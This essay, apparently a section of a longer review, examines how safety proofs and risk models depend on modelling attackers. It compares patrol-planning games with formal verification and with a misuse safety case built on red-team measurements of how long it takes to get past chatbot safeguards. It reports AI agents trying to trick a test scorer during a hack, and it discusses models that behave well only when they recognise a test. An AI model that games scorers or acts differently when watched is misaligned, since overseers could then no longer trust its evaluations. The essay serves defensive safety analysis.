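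Ammann answers this difficulty by arguing that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine is safe. In a harder case, she would show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating the whole body. She notes that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Here too, caution excludes some useful options, and a planner can decide whether to accept that.

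Human behavior is harder to bound than protein behavior. Another commenter asked how one would build such a cautious model of human psychology, and Ammann partly concedes the point in her post. She considers the approach less suitable where the outcome depends on what individuals do and their differences don't average out, and she does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. Applied to the patrol games, her distinction would make the approach more suitable for poachers, who together set thousands of snares, than for a lone terrorist at an airport.

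Some proofs model what an attacker can do without predicting what he will choose to do. Steve Omohundro, another contributor to the 2024 paper, writes in the same discussion that security needs a model of the attacker. If the attacker can reach a system only through its digital channels, proofs about the software are enough, but physical attacks also require a model of the device. He would apply this approach to machines that make DNA, which some people fear could help to produce a pathogen. The machines would accept only sequences that a safety board had approved, so nobody would need to predict who might try to make others.

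*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme on such proofs, cites the precedent of verified software components that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of these components was seL4, a small operating-system core. But a proof about "every attacker" covers only the attackers its model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers have hacked through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. The designers of GUARDS had a similar worry about airport screening.

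The British programme has moved towards problems where the attacker's choices matter less. Its funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), first hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme is starting with cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, names a verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. His reasons were the pace of AI progress and the quick feedback in information technology. A natural inference is that the change also helps with the modelling problem, since a firewall has to stop a forbidden message regardless of who sends it or why.

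### A safety case built on the attacker's effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a chatbot's developer might argue that the risk is low even though she cannot rely on a list of approved sentences. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is for an imaginary assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs programs that block suspicious messages, and bans repeat offenders.

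She first hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards. They work through a list of harmful requests, and she records how long each person takes to get useful answers. Bans would interrupt this work, so she separately estimates how much time an attacker loses to a ban and adds it to the recorded times.

The next step turns the delay into a risk. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that a novice succeeds after time t with an assistant that has no safeguards. He makes Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take him r/Q. If getting r answers past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r), his chance of success with the safeguards in place, p_post, satisfies

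p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

He gets just as far as before, but later. The yearly risk is then

(attempts per year) × (damage per success) × (average of p_post over the time attackers are willing to spend)

and the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and attackers must spend a week and a half getting round the safeguards for each week of useful work. Ninety of the attackers give up after 10 weeks and ten persist for 25. Without safeguards, an attempt has a 0.02% chance of success after 4 weeks, 0.2% after 10 and 0.6% after 25, so we would expect 0.24 successes a year, or about one every four years. With safeguards, attackers get 4 weeks of useful work done in 10 weeks and 10 in 25, so the expected number falls to 0.038 a year, or about one every 26 years.

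The ten persistent attackers account for more than half of the remaining risk. If there are 30 instead of 10, the risk nearly doubles, to 0.074 a year. The red team's work doesn't measure how many there are. Experts have to estimate that, along with the number of attempts and the damage from a success, just as experts supplied the range from which PROTECT's designers chose λ for Boston. Both fields have this gap because catastrophes are rare. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge it, calling theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They would use cautious values, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

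Their model has one advantage over PROTECT's. The Coast Guard's mock attackers could only judge how the new patrols would look to a terrorist, but a red team can try to break the safeguards, which lets the developer measure the delay they cause. The developer then has to judge only the attackers' persistence and numbers, so the lesson from Boston applies to about half of the calculation.

### Whether the strongest attacker is the one to plan for

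Clymer and colleagues treat their estimate as cautious partly because the red team is more skilled than the novices it represents. But in the two-target game, an attacker who chose badly did more harm under some plans, so planning for the most capable attacker was not cautious. This lesson comes from the patrol games, and Clymer and colleagues do not discuss it.

Whether the attacker is perfectly rational probably doesn't matter for most of their argument. The sooner a novice gets past the safeguards, the more answers he gets and the closer he comes to causing the harm the developer fears. The novice's gain and the developer's loss rise together, as in a zero-sum game, so his mistakes can only help her. The same is true of a thief who wants a secret file. A proof that covers every input to a program is safer still, because it covers clumsy inputs along with clever ones.

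The assumption is weaker where the attacker and the defender care about different things. For example, someone might write malicious software to shut down one company's network. A competent attacker would keep it inside that network to avoid attention. A careless one might release something that spreads to hospitals, an outcome he never wanted and the defender fears most. A red team of specialists working from a list of sensible requests would be unlikely to reproduce his mistake, but the developer could test for it by having some of the team imitate people who misunderstand what they are doing.

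AI systems can also do harm while pursuing goals that an observer would not guess. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face had spent days trying to trick the scorer of a test. Misreading such a goal would cause the same trouble as misjudging a terrorist's payoffs.

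### Attackers who change after the proof

A safety proof relies on a model of the world as it was when someone wrote the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a fault. If other drivers learn that such cars always give way and start driving more aggressively around them, the safety estimate may no longer hold. SHARP had to account for a similar change in players who played the role of poachers.

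Writers on AI themselves conclude that attackers adapt. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of threats to robots and similar systems, recommends testing safety checkers against attackers who deliberately target them, for instance through what the system observes or how it judges its own uncertainty, because tests with fixed disturbances are not enough. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. Ford and colleagues had found the same for patrol plans in their network games.

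Clymer and colleagues handle adaptation by having the red team keep searching for attack methods after release, including on the black markets where attackers trade them. The developer has a month to respond before it must restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of all the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because an attacker still needs time to do the rest of the work. They leave open what to do about harms that need only a few answers and a few days.

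Their attackers adapt only by finding new methods of evasion. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts a year and novices who make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. No attacker in the model gives up on the assistant and takes another route. A separate claim, based on expert assessment, covers the possibility that the assistant helps by some other path. CAPTURE similarly left out displacement. A developer who sees fewer suspicious requests would not know whether the attackers had stopped or gone elsewhere.

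AI attackers should be easier to study than poachers, because a researcher can run the same model against the same defences many times, reset it after each run, and then change the defences. That would give a defender the varied data that the early models of poachers lacked, and records of attacks she could not safely wait for. The benefit depends on the AI behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues include this as an explicit claim in their safety case, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it is hard to rule out that a system recognises a test and behaves well only during it.

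The results also go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking task, in hours of expert work, that an AI model can complete reliably. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then exceeded both trends. A certificate that allowed for a year of growth at the November rate would cover tasks 2.8 times as long, but at the February rate models would be completing tasks 5.9 times as long by the end of that year.

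An AI attacker's skill can increase even when the model keeps the same name. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI points out that these simulated networks had no active defenders, but its measure of task length also limits how much text a model can process, which understates what an attacker with a larger budget could do. Omohundro, replying to Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the prospect of much more powerful attackers is a reason to use proofs. This is a good argument for proofs that hold whatever the attacker's skill, but it counts against any proof that relies on a measurement of that skill.

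One remedy is to certify for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could run for a limited time and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They also give a formula that shows why this helps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

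With ε at 1%, that is 90% over 10 steps and 37% over 100. The formula is sound, but an attacker makes ε hard to estimate. Errors in a weather model turn up by chance, whereas an attacker searches for errors in a model of a defence and keeps using any he finds. If a developer measured ε before anyone was looking for errors, the estimate would be too low.

### Proving safety for a set of models

A developer who can't tell which attacker model is right can ask for a proof that holds for several. Dalrymple and colleagues build this into their definition, which allows a set of world models or a probability distribution over them. They want the models to represent both uncertainty with known odds and Knightian uncertainty, where the odds are unknown. Ammann keeps both in the 2026 plan. Robust patrol planners had already arrived at the same idea, using intervals and distances from a forecast.

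They also share the problem of deciding what belongs in the set. In the two-target game, the plan x ≈ 0.49 loses at most 3.15 against any quantal-response attacker whose λ is at least 0.5, which is better than the maximin plan. If the set also includes λ = 0, the plan can lose up to 3.73, and the maximin plan is better. Deciding whether to include λ = 0 takes judgement, as it did in Boston, because no proof can settle it.

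Developers may soon leave much of this modelling to AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as computer programs, which people could then inspect. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested how well language models do this, partly on games like those that patrol planners use. Of 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. Typical errors added something the real game did not have, such as an extra level of bidding. A planning program that relied on such a model would work out safe actions for the wrong game, however carefully it planned.

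How closely the result matched the reference varied more with the game being modelled than with the language model used. This suggests, though the researchers were not testing for it, that asking several language models for a world model might not produce a varied set, because they could all misread a situation in the same way. A proof that covered ten such models would look robust, but all ten might share the same mistake. The patrol researchers partly addressed this problem by including models built on different principles, such as an attacker who errs at random and one who avoids risk. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes another approach, in which a system keeps measuring the gap between its world model and events and correcting the model. This is still a proposal, and the system would need events to learn from.

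Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to the whole approach in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. He argues that a proof only moves the problem into the world model, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. Ammann replies that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets others inspect them. Her 2026 plan is closer to his position than she says. As AI takes over finding proofs, she expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she wants tools to help people audit those.

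The patrol programs offer some evidence on who is right. The designers of DOBSS wrote down their tie-breaking assumption, so Pita and colleagues could test it on students and other researchers could build programs that didn't need it, which supports Ammann. PROTECT's designers were just as open about setting λ to 1.5 in Boston, but this hasn't made the number any easier to check, because nobody has attacked the harbour.
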